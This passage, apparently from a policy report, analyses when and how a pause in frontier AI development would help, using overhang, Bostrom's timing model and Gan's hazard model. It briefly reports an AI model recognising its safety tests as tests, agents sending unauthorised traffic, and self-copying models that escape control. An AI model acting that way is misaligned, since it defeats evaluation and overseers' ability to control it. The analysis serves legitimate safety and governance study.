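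Barnett's method understates the compute needed to find an improvement, because he counts only published experiments, not failed ones, and most papers leave out the later, more expensive work of checking that an idea still helps in a very large model. But researchers with less compute would presumably use it more carefully, so they might need less than he estimates. He also counts improvements without weighing them by importance, so half the improvements need not mean half the progress. The compute used in the experiments has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take about $10^{24}$ operations, and a limit at that level may slow research.

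The lack of large-scale tests may be the most important gap a pause leaves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites practitioners who report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones, and a study finding that several of the most important improvements have different effects at different scales. During a pause on large runs, researchers could therefore build up a long list of promising methods without knowing which ones work at scale. Sorting them out afterwards would take time and give outsiders some intermediate models to examine. Stein-Perlman similarly argues that a very large training run goes better if the developer did one a tenth of the size the year before.

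So $a$ is probably well below 1 but well above 0 when large runs stop. If it were a half and chip production had stopped too, a one-year pause would end in a jump equal to about two and a half months of progress. A ban on the research itself would reduce the jump further. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level if the work became a crime, though he calls this speculative. But the smallest experiments would be nearly impossible to find, and AI systems that do research could make them more productive.

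### Whether other technologies caught up

AI Impacts reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for cases where progress rose steadily, halted, and then quickly returned to its old trend. A halt counted only if something outside the technology caused it and the technology's main input kept improving in the meantime.

Only one case, the land speed record, came close to catching up after a pause. It stopped rising in 1939, when war turned industry to other work. Engines kept improving, and jet engines appeared, though they became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed. The record still did not quite return to its earlier trend, and it soon stalled again.

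Other graphs showed the pattern expected from an overhang, but something else caused it. The capacity of optical cables paused and then caught up because the next design needed three changes at once. Particle accelerators advanced in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. American Prohibition seemed a promising example of overhang, because industry improved while alcohol was illegal, but the review found no usable data on the cost of making alcohol before and after.

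AI Impacts concludes that progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. The evidence is weaker than the number of graphs suggests, because very few of them include the kind of halt in question. The one clear case, land speed records, showed partial catch-up, but it differs from AI in ways that could make catch-up after an AI pause either weaker or stronger. Racing cars were a negligible market for jet engines, so the engines improved regardless, whereas AI developers spend enough on chips to affect how fast chips improve. There was also little money in breaking speed records, so nobody hurried to use the new engines, but AI companies would hurry to use better chips.

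Readers of the copy on the forum LessWrong, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, proposed cases that the review had missed. One was the American navy, which built aircraft carriers very quickly after treaties had restricted it between the world wars. The review's author agreed that the treaties might be relevant, but it is hard to say how much of the building resulted from the end of the limits and how much from the war. Another reader pointed to AI itself, where researchers have often set new records soon after better hardware let them try methods that had been impractical. That example is closer to the question than cars or ships, but it shows the effect of new chips rather than what happens after a ban.

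### Stopping chip production and lifting a pause in steps

An overhang matters only if developers can use it suddenly. A pause could end suddenly if its term ran out, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it because it feared a rival. AI Impacts thinks such endings are unusual, because temporary rules tend to last and governments rarely remove them completely. American scientists stopped all recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed them a year later under strict guidelines, some of which remain. But a company that pauses voluntarily can restart whenever it likes.

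The most direct remedy is to stop making training chips. The hardwired pause would do this, and factories could stay in business by making inference-only chips. This sets $h$ close to 0 in the worked example. Under a treaty that only tracks new chips, the chips accumulate under guard and become available for training if the treaty collapses.

Regulators can also lift a pause gradually, by limiting the size of training runs and raising the limit on a schedule. Belrose accepts that this helps but objects that the permitted compute would still grow faster than it would have done without a pause. That depends on the schedule. If the limit starts at the old size $C$ and grows by a factor $r$ each year, developers return to the old fivefold trend after

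$$t = \frac{P \ln 5}{\ln r - \ln 5} \text{ years.}$$

After a one-year pause, a limit on training compute that grows tenfold a year would let developers return to the pre-pause trend in 2.3 years. A limit that grows fivefold a year would preserve the full year of delay, because it matches the growth rate before the pause. It is harder to answer the worry that politicians would not stick to a careful schedule, since the unused chips would still be there and companies would lobby to use them.

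Developers could use those chips for work other than catching up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab that doubles its compute every six months and normally uses half of it for capability research. If the lab starts a year late, it has four times the compute and can follow its original path with one eighth of it. That frees three eighths of its compute for safety research or customers. This scenario is hypothetical, and the lab would need a reason not to use the surplus to go faster.

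A limit on training operations does not address algorithmic overhang, but regulators could compensate by starting with a lower limit. If methods had become three times as efficient during the pause, developers limited to a third of the operations used to train the last model before the pause could build one about as capable, then scale up in steps small enough to test. To set that first limit, regulators would have to know how much methods had improved while nobody was trying them at full scale.

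## The cost of delayed benefits

A pause that delays dangerous AI also delays whatever good the same AI would have done. If that includes cures for the diseases that kill most people, people will die waiting for them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. It surprised many readers because he had spent decades warning about human extinction.

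About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of age-related and other medical causes, or 62 million a year and about 7 million in the six weeks of Anthropic's delay. Those deaths can be attributed to a pause only if AI would have prevented them and the pause postpones the cures by its full length. But Bostrom argues that the world without superintelligence isn't safe either. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as others do.

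### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who may be born later, for future work. This choice shapes his results more than any other.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so he gives the average living person 40 more years. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate a person lives for another $1/0.0007$, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. If launching carries a probability $p$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

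$$(1-p)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad p < 1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%.$$

Nearly all of this comes from the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

### How long to wait for safety

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next lets safety research reduce the risk over time. People die at a constant rate $m_0 = 1/40$ a year before launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ after a successful one. The risk starts at $p_0$ and shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so that $p(t) = p_0e^{-rt}$. Expected remaining life is then

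$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\,\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr)\,\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term is life before launch, and the second is life afterwards for those who survive to see it. Another year of waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe by about $rp$. It also costs $m_0(1-p)$, the chance of dying in that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. The two balance, apart from the small term $m_1$, when the risk has fallen to

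$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should launch once the risk falls to about 19% ($p^*$). Starting from a 50% risk, that means waiting 9.4 years. If research halves the risk every year, they should wait 3.9 years, by which time the risk is 3.4%. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that $p^*$ is 69%, and people starting from 50% should launch immediately. The longest waits come when the risk is very high and research is slow but still useful.

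Assuming a constant death rate overstates the harm of short waits. A rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. If research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to 19% under the assumed death rate, but until it falls to 6% under the real rate of about 0.76%. The 6% threshold would rise as today's population aged.

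The real death rate also gives a simple test for a short pause. A one-year delay would lead to the deaths of at most 0.76% of the people now alive, so even on Bostrom's view it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right and the risk is at least several per cent, a one-year pause easily passes the test. For people who put the risk well below 1%, the pause would fail the test whatever the research achieved.

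### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then assumes that people discount future years of life at a rate of 3%, so they care less about a year the further off it is. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 undiscounted years and the 40 years about 18, which makes the longer life worth less than twice the shorter one instead of 35 times as much. He next supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. Finally, he adds risk aversion, since few people would flip a coin that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. The value of a life of $x$ discounted years then rises only as $x^{0.74}$.

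Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. The waits come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the limits in the second column follow from its formulas.

| Version of the model | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 50% a year |
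|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| With life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| With risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The 97% figure that critics quote most is the least robust number in the paper. A modest discount rate alone cuts it by more than half. The waits change less, and most are a few years long.

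A better life after launch shortens the waits only up to a point. With 3% discounting and risk falling by 10% a year, people should not launch immediately if the risk is above 34%, however good life would be afterwards, because waiting improves their odds of reaching it. But launching can still be optimal in the model when the risk is very large. In the last row, the launch after an 8.4-year wait has about a one in five chance of killing everyone.

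### Moving fast, then pausing briefly

These versions assume that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions by dividing the time before deployment at scale into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers can build AGI, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that.

He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of Phase 2, when researchers can finally test the real system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, 5 or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 16 months of Phase 2. Over the next five years, at 5% a year, it falls by only about a quarter of what remains.

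Suppose, in Bostrom's model, that AGI is five years away and the risk of launching it falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause after AGI arrives is nearly four months if today's risk is 5%, about nine months if it is 20%, and 16 months if it is 50%. If developers can also shorten the period before AGI (Phase 1), doing so is often best. At a 50% initial risk, they would skip the five years altogether and start the 16-month pause at once, launching five years sooner but at a risk of 26% instead of 20%. Bostrom's advice is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it.

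His advice depends on rates that he assumed. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Alignment researchers have learned things from today's models that they could not learn from weaker ones, as he would expect. But GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, so having the real system does not guarantee that researchers can find out what it would do. The pause in Phase 2 also requires whoever has the system to prevent its use, even inside the company, when it is most valuable.

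Bostrom adds tests to another version of the model, so that the wait depends on what researchers find. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. Testing shortens the average wait in half of his eight scenarios, because good results justify an earlier launch, and lengthens it in the other half. He warns that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. OpenAI released Astra although its testers could not tell whether it was safe.

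### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have lived later, and Bostrom's earlier work gives this great weight. "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argues from the impersonal view that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose 1% of that future, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction. A ten-year pause would lose about one hundred-millionth of it.

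The model's result changes even if future people count for much less than that. In the simplest version, if research reduces the risk by 10% a year, immediate launch is best when the risk is below 19%. That limit falls to 10% if losing all future generations is as bad as losing the 1,400 years that each living person might have, and to about 2% if it is nine times as bad.

Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. This caveat does little to reassure the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who objects in his critique *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom chose which calculation to publish first and is responsible for how policymakers use it. The objection has some force, since Bostrom's slogan is easier to remember than his assumptions.

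### What living people want

People alive today also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many want their grandchildren to have children, or humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom thinks that affection between living people roughly cancels out, because old people who would delay AI for their grandchildren's sake are offset by young people who would speed it up for their grandparents' sake. This argument leaves out concern for people not yet born. Haggstrom expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life.

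Who decides also matters. Humanity has not been asked whether to build superintelligence, as a heart patient is asked before surgery. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds it, and he criticises the paper for not mentioning consent. One reply is that patients need to know the odds before consenting, and the model is an attempt to estimate them.

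The arithmetic also gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom notes that $p$ can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Yet almost everyone would refuse to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. He could answer that killing people to save others is wrong in a way that taking a shared risk is not, but his model doesn't include that moral principle. The comparison suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide when the stakes are this high.

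In the model, people's interests conflict. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch, and many would die before a safer one. Policymakers who give extra weight to the worst off should therefore prefer shorter delays. If they thought people had already had a full life by about seventy, they would prefer longer delays, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects the full-life view, citing a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

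### Medical progress without superintelligence

The argument assumes that people now alive will die on roughly the present schedule unless someone builds superintelligence. If doctors learned to slow ageing by other means, far fewer people would die during a delay. According to Bostrom, if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would add no more to their risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does now.

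He tests this by assuming the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as Phase 2 begins. In one scenario with an 80% initial risk, the best pause grows from about 6 years to 18, and to 34 with a lower discount rate. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and his main tables assume there won't be one.

Most proposed slowdowns would leave existing models in use. Researchers could keep using them to look for drugs, and specialised medical systems might improve too. Regulators still take years to approve a new drug, whichever model helped to design it. A pause on frontier training would therefore delay cures by less than its full length if weaker models could do much of the research, though it would delay a cure for ageing by about its full length if finding one required superintelligence.

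### Whether the model ever says to launch

Another objection is that the model would postpone launch forever. Suppose it gives an optimal wait of three years. A year later, the average living person still has about 40 years left, because newborns have replaced some of the old people who died. A new calculation would seem to give three years again.

In the simplest version this is a mistake, because the best moment depends on the level of risk, which falls while people wait. Someone who starts with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait 9.4 years. A year later the risk is 45%, and the remaining wait is 8.4 years.

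The objection is right about the version of the model with risk aversion. That version counts years of life from the day of the calculation and gives so much weight to the first few guaranteed years that almost any delay seems attractive. If the risk is 50% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the optimal wait in the model is 1.9 years. By then the risk is still 49.9%, and a new calculation gives nearly the same answer. A planner who kept recalculating would therefore postpone the launch for a very long time instead of launching on the original date. This flaw comes from how the model handles risk aversion and does not affect the basic comparison of lives lost by waiting with lives saved.

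### Growth against extinction

Delay can also keep people poorer. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the planner's best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

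A simplified version shows why. Let $u(c)$ be how much a person values a year with consumption $c$. Another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction $g$ from then on, which is worth $g\,c\,u'(c)$ in each future year. It also has a probability $\delta$ of ending everything, which costs $\delta\,u(c)$ in each future year. The planner should continue as long as

$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} < \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

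The left side is the value of a year of life compared with what the person consumes in it. It rises as people get richer, because they value an additional year of life more and additional consumption less.

Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today, growth is 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value (logarithmic utility), that takes 40 years, and the total chance of extinction is 33%. If extra consumption loses value faster, with $u'(c)$ falling as $1/c^2$ instead of $1/c$, the planner stops the same technology after 4.5 years, at a total risk of about 4%.

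So the economic case for hurrying is weak for people who already have most of what money can buy, but stronger for the world's poor if the growth reaches them. Jones also finds that the planner should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well, presumably because extra years of life do not lose their value as extra purchases do. The argument therefore depends again on whether AI would cure ageing.

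### Other dangers that AI might reduce

Bostrom also includes threats to civilisation as a whole in the cost of delay. He thinks the risk from technologies other than AI is likely to grow, and that an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. A pause would delay that help.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares this background danger with the one-off risk of launching. If other threats had a 0.2% chance each year of ending civilisation and research cut the AI risk by 10% a year, waiting would reduce the total risk only until the AI risk had fallen to about 2%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. He also found that selfish decision-makers would rationally accept more risk, so better safety techniques might lead them to launch when they would otherwise have waited.

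The calculation assumes the background danger comes from something other than AI, but some of it comes from AI models that already exist or soon will, such as those that could help make a pathogen. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they will probably rise, and he takes this as a reason to keep a late pause short. The same worry could justify an earlier pause, before developers have built the systems that would cause the extra danger.

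### A pause that never ends

All these calculations assume that development resumes at the right time. Bostrom fears that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett of MIRI) has also argued against a pause, saying it could last indefinitely.

Bostrom suggests how a pause could continue indefinitely even if everyone wanted to resume eventually. Officials might keep postponing the launch, like a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not yet". Or the people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, with good reason to wait another few decades, after which a new group with the same reason would replace them.

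A pause by one company alone is unlikely to become permanent, since it loses its purpose once rivals catch up. The danger is greater under a global ban that states enforce strictly, because no developer anywhere could continue. Bostrom worries that the machinery needed to enforce such a ban might also push the world towards totalitarianism. He thinks a ban is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

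The life-expectancy model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a one-year pause would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. Launching now gives an expected 1,120 years of life, and launching after the pause gives 1,230. If the pause became permanent, people would get only their ordinary 40 years. The pause is therefore worthwhile only if it has less than about a 9% chance of becoming permanent. On the impersonal view, how long a ban lasts matters much more than whether it is called permanent. A ban that ended after a century would reduce the value of the future very little, though nearly everyone now alive would have died before it ended.

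This objection is weaker against Amodei's waiting period and the hardwired pause, which expire by default, than against the 2025 statement and MIRI's treaty, which do not. Supporters of the statement and the treaty would reply that an end date forces a launch even if nobody has made it safe. Bostrom sees some merit in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a set period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest data centres are idle.

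## When a pause would help most

Developers could pause now, wait until just before their models reach a dangerous capability threshold, or wait until an intelligence explosion, when AI does most of the research. Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before launching it. MIRI's proposed treaty implies instead that development should stop as soon as governments can agree.

### Three possible moments

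Pausing now would let researchers study models that already misbehave, while governments can still locate most of the world's AI chips. The AI Futures Project adds that early pacing would set a precedent and give regulators practice. But today's models are worse research assistants than their successors will be, and less like the systems people fear. Developers may also recover some of the lost time through faster progress later. If they recover half of a one-year pause, the pause adds a year now but takes six months from the more dangerous period. The pause is then worthwhile only if a month in that period is worth less than two months now.

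A pause just before a dangerous threshold could let researchers test systems close to the dangerous ones. According to *Slowing AI*, people often claim that time is most valuable in this "crunch time". One possible reason is that a company can apply burdensome safety measures to a critical model only once it exists. But a pause at this point would also postpone larger benefits than an earlier one, because the next model would be more useful. It also requires knowing where the threshold is, since a company that stops one model too late already has the dangerous system.

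A month's pause during an intelligence explosion holds back far more progress than the same pause earlier. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down at this stage, because haste is most dangerous then and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. But a company that pauses this late has to keep a very capable model safe while it waits.

### Risk from holding a model and from advancing

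Gan distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard is the monthly risk of operating a model of a given capability, which could turn against its developers at any time. Step hazard is the risk of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Developers who slow down without learning anything take the same steps but spend longer at each level, so their total risk rises.

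Safety research reduces both hazards. Let $S$ be the stock of safety knowledge, $h$ the state hazard of the current model, $k$ the step hazard per unit of capability gained and $v$ the speed of the gain. The hazard per month is then

$$\lambda = (h + kv)\,e^{-S}.$$

These monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month gives $H = 0.12$ over a year, or a probability of about 11%.

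Gan's scenario starts at the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control ($H = 1.386$). Both figures come from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, and many researchers put the risk far lower. Gan also assumes that state and step hazard are equal throughout the full-speed path, that compute doubles every six months, and that the danger ends after the 18 months. Capability rises slowly for a year and then very quickly, so three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months.

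### A twelve-month pause in the scenario

Even if safety research achieves nothing, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the risk. Keeping the first model for a year, at 0.00235 a month, adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard. But compute keeps growing, so when development resumes the company has four times as much and passes through the dangerous levels faster. It finishes only 5.2 months late, and the shorter exposure reduces the hazard by 0.201. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. A later pause leaves the company with a more dangerous model for the year, and a twelve-month pause that starts after about month 12.8 raises the risk.

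All of this reduction in risk comes from overhang, which is usually an argument against pausing. The reduction relies on Gan's assumption that step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. If one big jump is more dangerous than several small ones, as Belrose thinks, the reduction shrinks or disappears. If compute stopped growing during the pause, there would be no reduction, and the risk would rise to almost 76%.

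Month 12.8 is therefore not a general deadline, because it applies only when safety research is useless. In Gan's main version, a month of research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If the company resumes its old path after the pause, without catching up, a month of pause saves hazard at a rate of

$$mA - w,$$

where $m$ is the safety knowledge gained in the month, $A$ the cumulative hazard still ahead and $w$ the state hazard of the model the company is holding. At the start this is $0.0861 \times 1.386 - 0.00235$, or about 0.117. It falls as less hazard remains to prevent and the current model becomes more dangerous, and it turns negative at month 15.9. If the company moves its capability compute to safety research, the starting value is 0.255 and pauses help until month 16.7. If all its compute serves customers, pauses stop helping at month 14.8.

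Gan chose the 8.3% figure, which nobody has measured, so that a twelve-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's guess at the risk under a regime in which outside assessors limit each company's monthly risk. Such a regime would slow companies most when they were most dangerous, not at the start. The strong effect of an early pause in Gan's scenario is therefore partly an assumption.

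### Why early and late advice conflict

Gan and Bostrom disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how much safety research benefits from better models. In Gan's main version, capability research becomes 28 times as fast over the 18 months, while safety research at a constant share of compute gains nothing from better models or more chips. Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the real system. Gan tests part of this difference by letting safety research become three times as productive by the end of the period, and the best time for a twelve-month pause is still the start.

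The result changes if safety knowledge also goes out of date. If half of it is lost over the period and research becomes three times as productive, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2. Starting then cuts the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 if the pause begins at the start of the period. If half the knowledge is lost but productivity doesn't rise, the best start is month 2.1, and waiting until then brings almost no benefit. Someone who expects Soares's sharp left turn, after which old results stop holding, has more reason to delay the pause, provided that dangerous systems can still be studied safely.

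People also disagree about how dangerous it is to keep a powerful model during a pause. In Bostrom's main calculations, nearly all the AI risk comes from launching the system, so a finished system that nobody has launched is almost harmless. In Gan's scenario, holding the final model for one month without further safety work carries about a 45% chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's proposal would reduce this danger by giving companies a reason to stop using a misaligned model, not just to delay the next one. But a main reason for pausing late is that the model can help with alignment, which it can't do if nobody runs it. A late pause works best if only researchers doing safety work can use the model, under tight control.

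Gan assumes that danger ends after 18 months, which also favours early pauses. If some danger continues after that, knowledge gained at the end protects people for longer, so a late pause becomes more worthwhile.

### What a month is worth at ten times the speed

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. If AI research sped up by the same factor of ten, the length of task that models can complete would double every 12 days instead of about every four months. OpenAI's engineers needed two months to understand their agents' unauthorised traffic. In two months, task length grows by about 40% at today's pace and would grow 32-fold at ten times the pace. Regulators and others would still work at human speed, so for them a one-month pause would hold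 back as much change as a ten-month pause would now.

Alignment researchers gain less if AI speeds up only part of their work. If it makes a share $q$ ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, a month's pause yields

$$\frac{1}{1-q+q/10}$$

months of ordinary research. If AI speeds up half of the work, that is only 1.8 months, because people still do the other half at the old speed.

In Gan's scenario, capability research reaches ten times its starting speed at about month 16. The remaining cumulative hazard is then 0.91, and holding the current model adds 0.088 a month. The table applies Gan's formulas to a one-month pause at that point, varying only the speed of safety research. A one-month pause at the start lowers the hazard by about 0.11, slightly less than the 0.117 above, because each extra bit of knowledge removes a little less hazard than the last.

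| Share of safety research that AI speeds up tenfold | Months of ordinary research in one month | Hazard saved if the model stays in use | Hazard saved if holding the model is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Half | 1.8 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| All | 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

A month-long pause is worth more late than early only if AI speeds up at least about 70% of safety research, or a little under 40% if holding the model is harmless. The evidence from 2026 does not show whether the actual share is above or below these thresholds. Automated researchers did very well on failures that people could already measure, but they were not tested on finding unknown ones, and GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks that looked like safety research. The tenfold figure also applies to only one moment in the scenario. A month later, holding the model is much more dangerous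 and there is less left to prevent.

### Losing the means to pause

All of this assumes someone can still stop development when the time comes. MIRI's Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists 15 ways governments could lose that ability and rates how easily each could be reversed.

| How hard to reverse | What would weaken governments' ability to restrain AI |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI that need far less compute; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without people |
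| Difficult | Chips that governments cannot locate; chip factories that they cannot track; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; a society that depends on AI; more countries at the frontier or a war between major powers |
| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states that refuse inspections; threats of enforcement that nobody believes |

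Much of his argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run the finished model. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch even small groups of chips. Deleting the model wouldn't remove that need, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that all of them are gone.

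Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do enough AI research to help build a directly dangerous successor. Gan's scenario begins with the Automated Coder, which may meet that definition. So even the earliest pause in that scenario might come too late for limits on training to be enough. Barnett's argument favours stopping before AI can automate its own development, whereas the strongest arguments for a late pause rely on having such AI to help.

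Algorithmic progress sets another deadline. Suppose a dangerous model takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, an equally capable model could be trained within the $10^{24}$ limit in MIRI's draft treaty after 4.2 years. If it falls 60-fold a year, MIRI's highest estimate, that takes 1.1 years. The high estimate mostly measures how quickly followers catch up, so it is a reasonable guide to what a rule-breaker could do.

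These dangers are a reason to prepare early even for people who don't want a pause now. Barnett recommends that governments:

- find out where existing AI chips are and require new ones to report their location;
- keep chip manufacturing in few places;
- develop ways to check what chips are doing;
- make developers report capabilities and incidents;
- start sharing information with rivals, above all between the United States and China.

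In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) likewise want governments to build the capacity to regulate competently while avoiding overregulation in the short term. They think some policies can reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. But preparation does not delay the technical changes in the table's first row. Governments could track every chip and still lose their ability to restrain AI if companies trained a model that could automate research. If such a model is close, governments may also need to limit the most dangerous training.

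### Recognising the moment

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start at roughly the Automated Coder, which it defines as the point when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Outsiders can't observe that preference directly, and insiders may disagree about it. The team's median forecasts for reaching this point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members would start aggressive pacing now, while others think that would be neutral or only weakly good.

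Gan's scenario shows how little warning a regulator might get. At month 12, models have covered less than a third of the distance to the final level. They reach the halfway point at month 15.1, and less than a month later it is too late for a pause with the usual safety effort to help. If the same progress took 36 months, a twelve-month pause could help until month 30 even if safety research achieved nothing. A regulator who saw slow progress at month 12 could not tell which case it was.

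Measurements also arrive late. METR's November report on Anthropic described a speed-up that had already happened, and METR's task-length tests no longer work reliably for the best models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls for policymakers to urgently get more visibility into automated research. Better reporting would help, but Barnett warns that there may be no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

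One answer is to err on the early side. Suppose again that half of safety knowledge is lost and research becomes three times as productive. Pausing at the start of the period instead of at the best moment then gives up 3.1 percentage points of protection if the period lasts 18 months, and 6.2 if it lasts 36. Pausing too late can add risk. But these figures only compare dates after the Automated Coder. A pause years before it could use up a country's lead over its rivals, and the public might be less willing to support another one when it mattered more.

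Waiting for certainty is risky. The AI Futures Project fears that a government that planned to act at the Automated Coder milestone might change its mind, or that people might not agree the milestone had been reached until models had passed more dangerous ones. Its members therefore all support trying moderate measures now, such as requiring companies to spend 5 to 20% of their compute on published safety research. A government that already had inspectors could start a pause sooner after deciding on one. If research were running ten times as fast as it is now, three months spent setting up a pause would allow as much progress as companies now make in two and a half years.

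## Pauses triggered by capability thresholds

With an if-then commitment, a company decides in advance what would make it pause, instead of trying to recognise the right moment when it comes. The commitment has four parts: a capability threshold, a test that shows whether a model has reached it, the safeguards the company must have by then, and a pause if it doesn't have them. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped to develop the idea, put it this way: if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y, and if necessary it will delay deployment or development until it does. A reader quotes this formula in a comment on the LessWrong copy of his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

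Karnofsky argues that people can agree on such promises even if they disagree about when AI will become dangerous. Someone who thinks AI is twenty years from being able to mount a major cyberattack gives up little by promising to pause when it can, apart from the cost of testing. For someone who expects that ability next year, the same promise would bring a pause soon. The pause lasts only until safeguards are in place, so a company that can immediately show its model is safe loses hardly any time.

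A promise to pause at a capability threshold requires almost no sacrifice until a model crosses the threshold. That is also when the model is most valuable, so the promise is much easier to make than to keep. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about where to set the threshold, with sceptics wanting it higher than those who are worried.

### Coordinated pausing

One company's promise leaves its rivals free to carry on. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose that all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

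1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or developing biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The developer or a third party tells the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
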